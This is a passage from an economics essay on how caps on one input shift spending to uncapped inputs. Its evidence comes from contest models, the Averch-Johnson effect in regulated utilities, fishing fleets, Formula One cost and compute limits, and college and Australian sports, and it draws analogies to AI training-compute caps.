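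If both players respect the cap of 2, each has an expected profit of 35.5. If one cheats and keeps its effort in the uncapped activity unchanged, its most profitable effort in the capped activity is about 10.6. It then has a 70 percent chance of winning and an expected profit of 46.6, while the honest player's falls to 15.8. If both ignore the cap, each player's expected profit returns to 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player earns more by cheating whatever the other does, but both earn more if neither cheats than if both do.

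The model covers a single contest. Rivals who meet every year would have to weigh a one-time gain of about 11 from cheating against a loss of 10.5 in every later year if the agreement collapsed. That could be enough to make them keep to the cap, but only if each can tell when the other has cheated. A fine can also deter cheating, but if a regulator catches only half of all cheats, the fine has to exceed about 22 to remove the gain.

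Unequal rivals are not equally tempted to exceed the cap. When one player has a fourfold cost advantage in both activities and the cap is 4 units, the first unit above the cap is worth about 2.8 to either player. That unit costs the stronger player 1 and the weaker player 4, so only the stronger player gains by cheating. An inspector with limited resources should therefore watch the player with the lowest cost in the capped activity.

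The temptation also depends on σ. The results below extend the calculation for equal rivals to other values of σ, with the cap still at 2.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Saving per player from the cap | Value of the first unit above the cap, which costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (efforts add) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 1 (efforts multiply) | 10.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 16.9 | 9.4 |

The caps that save the most money are also the most tempting to break. When nothing else can replace the capped activity, the cap limits how well a player can perform, so exceeding it slightly gives a large advantage. A player gains little by cheating if a close substitute is available, because the player can legally buy nearly the same thing.

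In Hausken's model too, players can fail to reach an outcome that both prefer. In one of his examples, two players with similar costs would both earn more by giving up the constant-returns activity, but neither will do so alone. He suggests that they would need to coordinate, either by agreeing to compete less intensely or by removing their own ability to use the activity, as an army burns its bridges so that it can't retreat.

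### When rivals can see each other's early investments

So far the players have chosen all their efforts at the same time. *Dynamic Multi‐Activity Contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2012) splits the contest into two stages. Both players first choose their efforts in long-run activities, such as building up an army or a research staff. They then see each other's choices and choose their short-run efforts. Players in this two-stage contest spend less in total than players who choose everything at once.

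Münster (2006), in *Contests with Investment*, explains why visibility matters in a related model where the highest bidder always wins. A rival who sees an investment competes less hard later. If the investment is hidden, it has no such effect, and the contest works as if the players made all their choices at the same time. Münster's examples include companies that compete for government research contracts. They hire specialists long before an agency formally requests proposals, and a firm that first learns of the agency's interest from that request is usually at a severe disadvantage.

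Applying the multiplied formula to two stages shows how large the saving might be, though this calculation is new and comes from neither paper. In the example with a fourfold advantage in both activities, the stronger player raises its long-run investment slightly, from 8.0 to 8.5, because a bigger lead will discourage its rival. The weaker player cuts its long-run investment from 8.0 to 4.1, because narrowing the gap would make the stronger player spend more in the second stage. Each then spends only 6.3 on the short-run activity. Total spending is 25.1 instead of 32, and the stronger player's chance of winning rises from 80 to 85 percent. Equal rivals spend 25 each in both versions, so in this form of the model the saving comes entirely from inequality between the players.

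The implication for caps is also an inference. If a rule removes the long-run activity, each player's spending on the short-run activity rises from 6.3 to 11.1. Total spending falls only from 25.1 to 22.2, a saving of 12 percent, compared with 31 percent when the players choose everything at once. The saving is smaller because the visible lead was already holding down spending, and the cap removes that lead.

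If the rule removes the short-run activity instead, total spending also rises to 22.2, but the increase goes into long-run investment. The weaker player's investment rises the most, from 4.1 to 11.1, because narrowing the gap no longer provokes the stronger player into spending more later. An AI lab trains a model before running it for customers, so a training-compute cap resembles a limit on the early activity. If one lab's visible lead in training now discourages other labs, a cap could encourage them to spend more on what comes after training.

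These conclusions depend on both players investing at the same time in each stage. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2024) shows that when players take turns in a single activity, letting later players see earlier efforts raises total effort. Münster cites a result by the economist Avinash Dixit that, with two unequal players, total spending is higher than in a simultaneous contest if the favourite moves first, and lower if the underdog does.

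Experiments have not settled which prediction describes real behaviour. According to *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), an earlier laboratory study by Fonseca found that two equal players invested the same amount whether they moved at the same time or in turn, as theory predicts. But in the paper's own experiments, total investment fell when there were more stages at which players could see earlier investments, although theory predicted a rise.

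## How does regulating one input distort the use of the others?

Unlike laboratory contests, regulated industries show how firms adjust real equipment over decades to rules about a single input. Economists have studied American electricity companies most closely. For much of the twentieth century, each company had a local monopoly, and a state commission set prices that let it recover its operating costs and earn up to a certain percentage on its capital, meaning its power stations, lines and other assets. Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, argued that a company under such a rule buys too much capital and too little of everything else, so it doesn't produce its output at the lowest cost.

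This rule rewards capital rather than capping it, but like a cap, it changes the terms on one input and so alters how much of the others a firm wants to use.

### How the reward works

Suppose a company uses capital K and labour L to produce output F(K, L), which brings in revenue R. Labour costs w per unit, and each dollar of capital costs r a year. The regulator lets the company keep at most s per dollar of capital after it has paid its workers, so

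R − wL ≤ sK, with s greater than r.

When the regulator's limit on the rate of return binds, the company's profit is (s − r)K, where s is the allowed return, r is the cost of capital and K is the amount of capital. If capital costs 8 percent and the regulator allows 10 percent, every extra $100 of capital raises the permitted profit by $2 a year.

To find the most profitable mix of inputs under the limit, economists maximise

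R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK).

The multiplier λ is how much profit would rise if the regulator let the company earn one more dollar. It is zero when the limit doesn't bind. When the limit binds, λ stays below 1 because a company allowed an extra dollar would hold less capital and so give up some of the profit that the capital had entitled it to.

At the best mix, a small change in either input leaves the expression unchanged. For labour, this means that one more unit brings in revenue of w, just as in an unregulated firm. For capital, one more unit brings in only

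r − [λ/(1 − λ)](s − r).

Dividing the second amount by the first gives the ratio of the extra output from capital, F_K, to the extra output from labour, F_L:

F_K/F_L = r/w − [λ/(1 − λ)](s − r)/w.

A cost-minimising firm would stop adding capital when the ratio of capital's marginal product to labour's fell to r/w. The regulated company keeps going, so its last units of capital produce too little to justify their cost. With r = 8 percent, s = 10 percent and λ = 0.5, λ/(1 − λ) is 1, and the company acts as if capital cost 6 percent rather than 8.

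The amount of extra capital the firm buys depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. A fall in the apparent cost of capital from 8 to 6 percent multiplies the ratio of capital to labour by (8/6)^σ, an increase of 15 percent if σ is 0.5, 33 percent if σ is 1, and 78 percent if σ is 2. The waste is much smaller. If σ is 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, using a third more capital per worker raises the cost of the same output by only about 1 percent.

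*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that a more generous allowed return reduces the distortion. A high enough limit on the return doesn't bind, so it distorts nothing. The table shows this for a company whose revenue rises by 0.375 percent when it adds 1 percent to either input. Without regulation, the company would earn 13.3 percent on its capital.

| Allowed return (s) | λ | Cost of capital the company acts on | Capital per worker, compared with the cheapest mix |
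|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 0 | 8.0% | No change |
| 12% | 0.17 | 7.2% | 11% more |
| 10% | 0.50 | 6.0% | 33% more |
| 9% | 0.72 | 5.4% | 48% more |

If the regulator allowed exactly 8 percent, the company would earn no profit above its cost of capital whatever it did, so it would have no reason to prefer one mix of inputs to another.

The reward can also lead a company to enter other businesses. Averch and Johnson, who applied their model to telephone and telegraph services, found that a regulated firm may expand into a second regulated market even at a loss. Assets there add to the total on which the firm earns a return, so it may drive out lower-cost competitors.

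### Did the utilities overbuild?

Three tests in the 1970s found this distortion. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, compared the extra output from capital and from fuel with their prices at 110 power plants built between 1948 and 1966, and found that companies had used too much capital at 105 of them. Spann (1974), in *Rate of Return Regulation and Efficiency in Production*, estimated λ directly, at 0.50 to 0.57 for 35 new plants and 0.66 to 0.68 for 24 large companies. The λ of 0.5 in the example above is close to the estimates for new plants.

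Petersen (1975), in *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects*, tested the table's prediction that costs, and capital's share of costs, rise as the allowed return approaches the true cost of capital. Data from 1966–68 on plants that had recently expanded supported the prediction. Unit costs were also about 7 percent higher in states with a regulatory commission.

William Boyes found no effect in 60 plants that opened between 1957 and 1964. He estimated λ at 0.02, which he could not distinguish from zero.

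The disagreement arises partly because capital in a power plant is hard to measure. McKay (1978), in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, rebuilt the data behind the three positive results and found serious faults in each. A generating company can replace fuel with capital mainly by buying a more efficient plant, which burns less fuel per kilowatt-hour. But Courville measured capital by the plant's total cost, which mostly reflects its size. McKay found that cost per unit of capacity explained less than 1 percent of the differences in fuel efficiency between plants.

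Petersen's comparison had a simpler flaw. Most of the plants in states without a commission were in Texas, and all seven Texas plants burned only gas, compared with 4 of the 46 plants in states with commissions. Gas plants are cheaper to build because they need no coal-handling equipment, so the difference in costs may have had nothing to do with regulation. McKay showed that property and income taxes make capital look more expensive to a company, and that with these taxes included, an estimate of λ as high as Spann's was compatible with an efficient mix of inputs.

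McKay then ran a test based on fuel efficiency and found no bias towards capital. But McKay's data could not show whether companies had enlarged their asset bases by choosing coal over gas, building plants when they could have bought power from a neighbour, or retiring old plants early.

Later work did not settle the matter. *A Frontier Approach to Testing the Averch-Johnson Hypothesis* finds that 337 plants used too much capital relative to fuel, but not relative to labour. The excess was not significantly related to the gap between the allowed return s and the cost of capital r. Theory predicts that the allowed return should affect overbuilding, though not that a wider gap means more of it, as the table shows.

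Schankerman and Nadiri studied the Bell System, the regulated American telephone monopoly, from 1947 to 1976. They estimated that it had invested too much in physical capital, which returned about 4.5 percent, and too little in research and development, which returned 10 to 15 percent. Regulation that favoured equipment over research would produce this pattern, but slow adjustment or the uncertainty of research could too.

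### Why the effect may be weaker in practice

Averch and Johnson assumed that the regulator holds the company to its allowed return at every moment. In practice, commissions set prices at occasional hearings, and a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings until the next hearing. This regulatory lag gives it a reason to choose the cheapest mix of inputs. The longer the lag, the more the company behaves like an ordinary firm facing a fixed price.

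After the oil shocks of the 1970s, many commissions let companies pass changes in fuel costs directly to customers, which removed much of the reward for saving fuel. The plants in the three positive studies all predate that change. If lag was keeping companies efficient at the time, a large bias in those years is harder to explain, which is another reason to take McKay's criticisms seriously.

The model also applies only if the allowed return, s, exceeds the cost of capital, r. Rothwell and Eastman, in *A Note on Allowed and Realized Rates of Return*, found that both allowed and earned returns were below the market cost of capital after 1979. A company in that position loses money on each new asset and would rather build too little. Regulators can also audit large projects and exclude wasteful ones from the asset base. Managers may care about things other than profit. If a tighter limit on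 returns leaves shareholders little to gain from cutting costs, managers may spend more on staff and comfortable offices, wasting labour as well as capital.

### What changed when regulation ended

In the late 1990s several American states made their utilities sell power plants or transfer them to unregulated affiliates, which allowed a cleaner test. Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, compared these plants with nearby ones that burned the same type of coal and whose regulation did not change. The best evidence for Averch and Johnson concerns sulphur pollution. A coal plant can meet sulphur limits by installing a scrubber, which cleans the exhaust and costs roughly $400 per kilowatt of capacity, or by switching to lower-sulphur coal. Regulated plants were more likely to install scrubbers, and deregulated plants were more likely to switch coal.

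Cicala also found that deregulated plants paid 12 percent less for coal but no less for gas. Averch and Johnson's theory doesn't explain this difference well. Gas has a public market price, so a regulator can see whether a company is overpaying, but companies buy coal through confidential contracts. A company that can pass its fuel bill on to customers has little reason to bargain hard over a price nobody else can check.

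The size of the coal saving is in dispute. Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) re-estimated it in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, a comment on Cicala's paper. Using methods that give less weight to extreme cases, they found a saving of 3 to 5 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. Seven plants belonging to one Illinois utility accounted for the difference from Cicala's estimate. That utility had renegotiated an unusually expensive coal contract in 1992, years before Illinois considered deregulation. Cicala published a reply the same year as the comment. Han and colleagues did not re-examine the scrubbers, so their comment does not affect Cicala's finding about them.

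### Boats, hulls and fishing days

Fishing comes much closer to a contest with a capped input. In many fisheries, the government limits the fleet's total catch for the season and closes the fishery when the boats reach that limit. Each boat's share then depends on its fishing power relative to the fleet's, much as in the raffle formula, and any extra fish one crew catches leave fewer for the others.

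Governments first tried to slow the race for fish by limiting the inputs they could count. In 1969, Canada began restricting the number of salmon boats in British Columbia. Owners replaced small boats with large ones. When officials limited tonnage too, owners invested in engines, nets and electronics. In Bristol Bay, Alaska, salmon boats that use drift nets can be no longer than 32 feet, so builders made them wider and deeper, with more powerful engines. Fisheries economists call this investment in unrestricted inputs "capital stuffing".

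Dupont (1991), in *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery*, estimated how far owners of British Columbia salmon boats could replace restricted inputs with unrestricted ones. Substitution was possible but limited, and its extent varied by boat type.

Contest theory offers a second reason for the spending on new equipment, one that is consistent with limited substitution. With equal rivals and a prize of 100, each of ten boats would spend 9. If the government cuts the fleet to five, each boat can expect a larger share of the prize and spends 16, so total spending falls only from 90 to 80. Salmon prices also rose in the 1970s, which made the prize bigger. Owners would therefore have spent more on each boat even if engines and electronics had been poor substitutes for hulls, so the growth in spending per boat doesn't by itself show that they were good ones.

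Limits on fishing time had a more dramatic effect in British Columbia's halibut fishery, where the season shrank from 65 days in 1980 to 6 days in 1990 because the fleet caught its total faster and officials kept closing the fishery earlier. Crews fished around the clock, even in bad weather, and most of the catch was frozen because it all arrived at once.

In 1991 Canada gave each halibut boat its own share of the total catch. This limited each boat's output, whereas the limit in force throughout the race for fish had applied only to the fleet's total. A crew with its own quota can't gain fish by being faster than its neighbours, so it has no reason to spend money on speed. The season lengthened to more than 200 days, and crews could sell fresh fish at higher prices.

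Individual quotas, which limit the weight of fish a crew may land, can also tempt crews to throw back small fish to make room for more valuable ones, or to report less than they caught. A quota works only if officials can measure the output it limits, so they have to monitor catches closely.

### How far and how fast firms adjusted

The speed of adjustment depended mainly on how long the equipment lasted. A power company chooses most of its mix of capital and fuel when it designs a plant, then runs that plant for decades, so a rule that changes the best mix affects new plants first. Changing coal suppliers or buying new nets takes far less time. An early measurement may therefore capture only the quick substitutions.

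Firms can be slow to undo a distortion. Grafton, Squires and Fox (2000), in *Private Property and Economic Efficiency*, compared halibut boats before and after quotas were introduced in 1991 and found that efficiency gains could take several years to appear. Older rules that tied fishing rights to particular boats, and restrictions on transferring quota, held back these gains.

The evidence from utilities on the size of the distortion is weaker than the fame of the Averch–Johnson effect suggests. Their choice of scrubbers points to a real shift towards capital, but economists have not agreed on a figure for the industry as a whole. Fishing boats changed more visibly, partly because their owners were racing. A monopoly utility responds only to the regulator's terms, while a boat owner also responds to what other owners buy, so estimates from utilities can't show how rivals would react to a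 cap. Fishing is a closer match, but the number of boats and the value of the catch changed along with the rules, so the rise in spending on uncapped inputs doesn't measure σ.

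## Where did the money go when sports capped part of their spending?

Sports publish their rules and results, so outsiders can see which inputs a limit covers and who wins afterwards, but clubs and teams rarely disclose their spending in detail. Formula One has the most elaborate limits. Its teams design and build their own cars, and the FIA, which governs international motor sport, restricts track testing, wind tunnel use, computer simulation and, since 2021, most spending on performance.

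### What Formula One's cost cap covers

The cap applies to the cost of designing, building, testing and racing the cars. The FIA set the following base figures, before adjusting for inflation.

| Season | Base cap | Races covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145 million | 21 |
| 2022 | $140 million | 21 |
| 2023 | $135 million | 21 |
| 2024 | $135 million | 21 |
| 2025 | $135 million | 21 |
| 2026 | $215 million | 24 |

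Formula 1 teams may spend more when the season is longer. The FIA's *2021 Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2021) allowed $1.2 million for each extra race, and its *Formula 1 Financial Regulations* (2024) raised that to $1.8 million.

Formula 1's cost cap rose in 2026 by less than the difference between the base figures, which is the $80 million increase Barretto gives in *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*. Williams exceeded the 2025 cap by £627,000, which the FIA described as 0.48 percent. That implies a 2025 cap of about £131 million, or roughly $165 million at the exchange rate in the earlier rules. By that measure, the cap rose by about 30 percent. The 2026 cap also covers more kinds of cost, according to Motorsport Week, although the teams and the FIA agreed to exclude parental leave and staff entertainment.

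Formula 1's 2021 rules exempt from the cap the pay of drivers and the three other highest earners, marketing, property costs, the legal, finance and human resources departments, flights and hotels for races, and staff bonuses up to a limit. The FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) keep the exemptions for drivers and the top three. Engines have had a separate cap since 2023, initially $95 million a year and $130 million from 2026. In the first review under that cap, the FIA (2024) found reporting errors by Alpine and Honda, but both had spent less than the limit.

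Many of these exemptions, such as the one for parental leave pay, have little to do with winning races. Drivers and star designers do affect results, so their exempt pay is the obvious place for displaced money to go.

Some of the money stayed with the teams. According to its accounts, Mercedes's Formula One company made a profit of under £15 million in both 2019 and 2020, about £69 million in 2021 and about £90 million in 2022. Its profit rose by more than its revenue between 2020 and 2021, so part of the gain came from lower costs. Contest theory predicts this when rivals can keep the money a cap stops them from spending.

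### From the track to the simulator

Long before the cost cap, Formula One limited track testing. Testing peaked in 2006, when 61 drivers covered well over 400,000 km, according to Autosport. Each of the 11 teams averaged about 36,000 km, or nearly 120 race distances. Before the 2009 season the teams agreed to stop testing between races to save money, and by 2012 each had about 15 days of testing a year. In 2025 pre-season testing lasted only three days. PlanetF1's *Key F1 2026 calendar landmark as extensive testing schedule confirmed* lists 11 days for 2026, when the cars and engines were new.

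Observers noticed the shift immediately. In January 2009, Saward (2009) wrote in *Formula 1's virtual reality* that the big teams' battle had moved from the race tracks to their factories, which had wind tunnels with moving floors, engine test beds that imitate changing loads, and rigs that shake a whole car as a track would. Two months later, Baldwin (2009) reported in *Test ban puts F1 drivers on virtual tracks* that drivers expected to spend more time than ever in simulators, where Lewis Hamilton would learn every corner of the new Abu Dhabi circuit before anyone had raced there.

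The teams' accounts don't list simulation spending separately, so it is unclear how much it rose. Computers were also getting cheaper and simulators better, so teams would have moved some work indoors even without a ban. The financial crisis was cutting budgets at the time too, and Honda left the sport in December 2008.

The testing ban may still have helped smaller teams. A later Autosport article argues that simulators must have helped teams that sometimes lacked the time and money for extensive testing. If so, simulators were a cheaper and good enough substitute for testing, and the ban made the contest more even.

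Teams also spent money on running old cars. The testing rules distinguish current cars from previous ones, which comply with the technical rules of earlier seasons. Running an old car teaches a team little about its new design, but it lets a driver practise and learn a circuit. The FIA has limited this too. Under changes for 2027 in its *2026 Formula 1 Sporting Regulations* (2026), a team may not run a previous car at a circuit in the 60 days before a race there.

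The same document limits each team to 59 people working on the cars at a race in 2027 and 58 in 2028. The limit applies to people at the circuit, so a team can move some of the work to its factory, where engineers and reserve drivers can use information from the track to work on the car's set-up during a race weekend.

### Rationing wind tunnels and computation

Once simulation had replaced track testing, the teams agreed to limit simulation too. They set a joint limit on wind-tunnel hours and computing power, so a team could use more of one if it used less of the other. Because the agreement measured computing in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second, it is the closest parallel in sport to a limit on the computing power used to train AI models.

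High Power Media's *CFD*, an article by the engineer Rob Lewis, explains how teams responded. CFD, or computational fluid dynamics, is the simulation of air flowing around a car. Most teams chose an allowance of about 20 teraflops, enough for 163 of the six-core processors then in use. But the rules counted each chip's theoretical peak speed, which no chip reaches in practice. If a manufacturer altered a chip so that it lost 25 percent of its theoretical speed but only 5 percent of its real speed on these simulations, a team could fit a third more chips into its allowance and get about 27 percent more useful computing.

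Teams therefore bought specialised hardware and often discarded machines that still worked well, so the limit did not save them money. They also rewrote their software to use less computing and searched old simulations for information they had missed. Even so, most Formula One teams couldn't spare the computing to simulate how airflow changes from moment to moment or to let computers search for better shapes automatically, as car makers were starting to do. They went back to drawing parts and testing them one by one.

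In 2021 the FIA separated the two allowances, so teams could no longer trade wind-tunnel time for computing, and made both depend on a team's championship position. The FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Operational Regulations* (2026) divide the year into six periods of about two months and set each team's allowance at a percentage of a standard amount, from 70% for the champion to 115% for a team in tenth place or lower.

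| Championship position | Wind-tunnel runs per period | Hours with the wind on | New car shapes simulated | Computing allowance (million units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (70%) | 224 | 56 | 1,400 | 4.2 |
| 5th (90%) | 288 | 72 | 1,800 | 5.4 |
| 10th or lower (115%) | 368 | 92 | 2,300 | 6.9 |

The bottom team's allowance is 64 percent larger than the champion's. Allowances for the first three periods depend on last year's final standings, and those for the other three depend on the standings partway through the current season. A team that goes over a limit loses at least ten times the excess from its next allowance. With a limit of 320 wind-tunnel runs, for example, a team that did 325 would be allowed at most 270 in the following period.

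A unit of computing is one processor core running at one gigahertz for an hour. The champion's 4.2 million units are enough to run about 1,000 cores at 3 gigahertz nonstop for eight weeks.

This measure counts a processor's cycles but not how much work it does in each. Simon Williams, Mercedes's head of aerodynamic software, said the aim was to maximise the work done per cycle, according to Autosport's *How F1's level playing field rules have impacted computer chip choices*. The team had switched to new AMD processors in 2020 because of the coming cost cap and new testing limits, and its simulations ran 20 percent better, compared with the usual gain of 1 or 2 percent from a new generation of chips.

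The FIA has closed several gaps. Any processor a team uses must now be available to every other team, which rules out a chip made for one team. Teams may not declare a processor speed below the manufacturer's standard, and they must run the core calculation on ordinary processors until 2028, when new rules will allow graphics chips. The limit on new car shapes also stops a team from turning every gain in speed into more designs.

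The computing allowance still covers only the solver, the program that calculates the airflow. It does not cover preparing a simulation or analysing its results, and the rules explicitly count machine learning based on those results as analysis. A team can therefore learn more from each simulation by using as much computing as it can afford.

### Star designers, sister companies and earlier seasons

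Formula 1's cost cap gave teams a reason to look for people and work that it didn't cover. RaceFans' *Why the budget cap could be F1's next battleground* (December 2021) argued that exempting each team's three highest salaries would let rich teams hire and keep star designers and strategists. A fourth star's salary counts towards the cap, so a team can pay it only by cutting something else. The exemption therefore directs bidding towards a few stars.

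The best-known example is Adrian Newey, who designed many of Red Bull's championship-winning cars and joined Aston Martin in 2025. Press reports put his pay at up to £30 million a year, including bonuses, which is about a fifth of a team's entire cap. One hire doesn't show that senior pay rose in general, and teams don't publish individual salaries.

Growing revenue could also explain high offers. Formula One's revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2019 to about $3.4 billion in 2024, and the teams receive a large share of it. But a team already spending up to the cap can use extra revenue only for exempt spending or profit. Growth and the cap probably raised offers together, and comparing pay before and after 2021 could not separate their effects.

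Large teams also had more staff than they could afford under the cap. *The 2021 F1 cost cap explained* anticipated that Mercedes, Ferrari and Red Bull might have to restructure and redeploy people. Some staff moved to other racing teams, and others to engineering businesses under the same owners. Mercedes engineers worked on an America's Cup yacht, and Red Bull engineers worked on a sports car. Such work is exempt from the cap because it is unrelated to Formula One, but what engineers learn from it may still be useful on a racing car.

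The FIA tried to make Formula One's spending cap cover work done outside the team itself. In 2021, a team whose own accounts covered less than 95 percent of its Formula One costs had to add its sister companies' accounts until they reached that threshold, which had risen to 98 percent by 2024. Any remaining Formula One costs elsewhere in the group also count, and a team can't hide them by buying from a sister company below a fair price. In 2023 the FIA told teams that they had to count the cost of know-how developed in other divisions if they used it on the racing car. The wind-tunnel and simulation limits also include tests that outside companies run for a team. These changes show where the FIA expected money to go, but not how much had gone there.

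Teams can also shift spending to a year when the limit matters less. A team that starts early on a new type of car can gain a long-lasting advantage, and Haas and Sauber had sacrificed earlier results to prepare for the 2022 rules. The FIA therefore banned aerodynamic work on the 2026 cars until January 2025. The Race's *How F1's aero development ban for 2026 cars will work* explains that the ban kept this work within the 2025 cap and testing limits. Teams could still choose when in 2025 to stop improving the current car.

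The same capped budget also buys less where salaries are higher. Audi's Formula One team gets a higher cap because it is in Switzerland, where salaries are 35 to 45 percent higher than in Britain and Italy, according to RacingNews365.

### Red Bull's overspend in 2021

Red Bull's Max Verstappen won the drivers' title on the last lap of the first season under the cap, so any overspending by his team was bound to be controversial. Red Bull reported costs of £114,293,000, below its limit of £118,036,000. According to the FIA's *RBR Public Summary ABA / Article 6.32* (2022), the team had wrongly left out or adjusted £5,607,000, which put it £1,864,000, or 1.6 percent, over the cap. The FIA acknowledged that if Red Bull had treated a tax credit correctly, the excess would have been £432,652, or 0.37 percent.

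The summary lists 13 errors, nine of which concern exemptions. They involve costs such as catering, bonuses, travel, maintenance and pay for staff on long-term sick leave. The FIA found no evidence of bad faith, but a cap with many exemptions gives teams many chances to classify costs in their own favour.

In October 2022 Red Bull accepted a $7 million fine, about three times its official overspend, and a 10 percent cut in its wind-tunnel and simulation allowance for 12 months. The cut reduced its allowance as champion from 70 to 63 percent of the baseline. Losing testing time was potentially more serious than the fine because a team could not buy it back, but Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, so the effect is hard to see in the results.

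Breaches have been rare since then. According to Motor Sport Magazine's *What is Formula 1's cost cap?*, all ten teams complied in 2022 and 2023. In the review of 2025, nine of 11 did. *FIA confirm Williams’ minor 2025 Cost Cap overspend breach* reported in November 2026 that Williams had left out the administrative costs of changing its company structure, and that Alpine had made reporting errors but stayed under the cap. Williams was fined and lost 1.5 percent of its testing allowance for a year. This record suggests that teams generally follow the rules as written, which makes the exemptions more important.

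### Did the field become closer?

The cap restrained only the teams that would otherwise have spent more, so it should have helped the others catch up. Race results are hard to interpret because new technical rules, meant to help cars follow one another closely, took effect in 2022. The sliding scale started in 2021 at between 90 and 112.5 percent and widened to its present range in 2022.

New technical rules often give one team an early lead, so it makes sense to compare seasons at the same stage after a rule change. The previous major change to the cars' aerodynamics came in 2017, four years before the cap. The table shows the share of races that the most successful team won in each season.

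| Season under the technical rules | Without a cap (2017–2020) | With a cap (2022–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 77% |
| Second | 52% | 95% |
| Third | 71% | 38% |
| Fourth | 76% | 58% |
| Average | 65% | 67% |

Mercedes became more dominant as the rules aged without the cap, whereas Red Bull's early lead disappeared under it, and four teams won at least four races each in 2024. The cap would produce this pattern if it stopped the leader from extending its lead by spending more. But the averages are almost the same, and two sets of four seasons are very little evidence. Race wins also don't measure the gaps between the slower teams.

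A better test would use the differences in how the rules affected teams. The technical rules applied to everyone equally, but the cost cap restrained teams that had been spending heavily, and the sliding scale depended on where a team had finished. Ferrari had one of the largest budgets but came only sixth in 2020, so in 2021 it faced the cap but had more wind-tunnel time than Mercedes. Results from many such teams could show which rule mattered more, but with ten teams and only a few large budgets, the comparison is weak. Even a clear result would not show whether the cap had reduced total effort or moved it to exempt activities.

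### Coaches and sports science in Australian football

The Australian Football League has capped player pay since 1987 but did not limit spending on coaching, medicine and sports science until 2015. Between those years, clubs, especially the richest, hired more assistant coaches, fitness staff and analysts. From 2005 Collingwood, one of the wealthiest clubs, flew players to Arizona to train at high altitude. By the early 2010s, the biggest spenders were putting several million Australian dollars a year more into their football departments than the smallest spenders.

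In 2015 the league introduced a "soft cap" on football spending other than player pay, with a tax on any excess. When the pandemic cut its income, the league lowered the cap from about A$9.7 million per club to about A$6.2 million for 2021. Clubs cut coaching and support jobs, and many of the remaining staff took on more work. The league later reversed only part of the reduction.

The growth before 2015 fits the idea that clubs moved money they could not spend on players to the people who trained them, but higher revenue also explains much of it. The league's broadcasting contract rose 60 percent, from A$780 million for 2007–2011 to about A$1.25 billion for the next five years. The player cap rose too, so clubs were spending more on both players and staff. The difference between clubs is more informative than the total, because the league held player pay to similar levels everywhere. A rich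 club could use its advantage only in the football department, and the gap between clubs opened there.

The limits since 2015 show that the league considered the earlier spending a race in which no club could cut back alone without falling behind, but they can't prove that this spending was a substitute for player pay.

### Unpaid players and well-paid coaches

American college sport had a far tighter limit. For decades the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which sets the rules for most university sport, barred universities from paying players a salary. Universities could offer a scholarship and, later, a modest amount for living costs. Football and men's basketball earned large sums from television and tickets.

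Universities still had to compete for the best players, and they did so by hiring coaches with winning records and building expensive facilities. According to *USA Today* surveys, average pay for head football coaches at the top level rose from about $950,000 in 2006 to about $2.7 million in 2019. Clemson University opened a $55 million football centre in 2017 with a slide, miniature golf and a bowling alley. Such a building is partly a way of paying players in kind, since a recruit could not accept $50,000 in cash but could use facilities that cost far more.

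In *Who Profits from Amateurism?* (2020), the economist Craig Garthwaite and colleagues studied the accounts of athletic departments from 2006 to 2019. They found that less than 7 percent of revenue from football and men's basketball reached the players through scholarships and living costs, compared with about half in the main professional leagues. When revenue from these two sports grew, departments spent more on coaches, facilities, other staff and sports that lose money. The money that paid for athletes in sports such as rowing or swimming therefore left the contest for football and basketball players.

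Rising revenue is again a strong rival explanation. The Southeastern Conference, one of the richest groups in college football, paid each member university about $21 million in 2013–14 and about $51 million in 2022–23. Universities would have raised coaches' pay somewhat whatever the rules on players. But revenue alone does not explain why leading college coaches earn as much as many coaches in the National Football League (NFL), whose teams take in several times more money. Colleges had more of each extra dollar available for coaches because, unlike NFL teams, they did not have to share about half of their income with players.

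Unlike the Australian league, the NCAA could not cap coaches' pay. It tried in 1991, limiting one assistant basketball coach per team to $16,000 a year. The coaches sued under antitrust law, won in a federal appeals court in 1998, and later received $54.5 million in a settlement. A rule-maker that can't legally limit spending on the substitute has to accept the shift or loosen the original cap.

College sport eventually loosened its limits on player income, and since 2021 players have been able to earn money from endorsements and other uses of their name and image. Donors quickly formed groups, called collectives, that raised money to pay players at a particular university. Many of the collectives' deals resembled salaries, with a few promotional appearances attached.

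A court settlement then let universities pay players directly from July 2025. Each university could pay them up to about $20.5 million in the first year, based on 22 percent of the largest programmes' average revenue from sources such as broadcasting and tickets. The cap covers only what the university pays, so payments by outsiders could still give one team an advantage. The settlement therefore requires players to report outside deals worth $600 or more. Deals with donor groups or other parties tied to the university must also have a genuine business purpose and a price in line with similar deals. Several donor groups paid players large sums before these checks began, much as Formula One teams had moved development into earlier seasons.

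If the ban on paying players was the main cause of high coaching salaries, the new payments should eventually hold those salaries down. The first season gave little sign of this. In late 2025 Louisiana State University dismissed a football coach to whom it owed more than $50 million and hired another for about $13 million a year. The first sum came from contracts signed under the old rules, but the university agreed to the second after direct payments to players had begun. One university's choices don't establish a trend. However, coaches still help to attract and develop players, and a university that has reached its limit on player pay can still spend more on a coach.

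## What did states build when treaties limited only some weapons?

States that limit arms by treaty face the same problem as a sports league, but have no governing body that can close gaps in the rules. The FIA can do so before the next season, whereas every state has to consent to each new limit on itself. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 and the nuclear agreement of 1972 all left some weapons unlimited, and states then built more of them. It is harder to show that the limits caused this.

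### Battleships capped, cruisers left open

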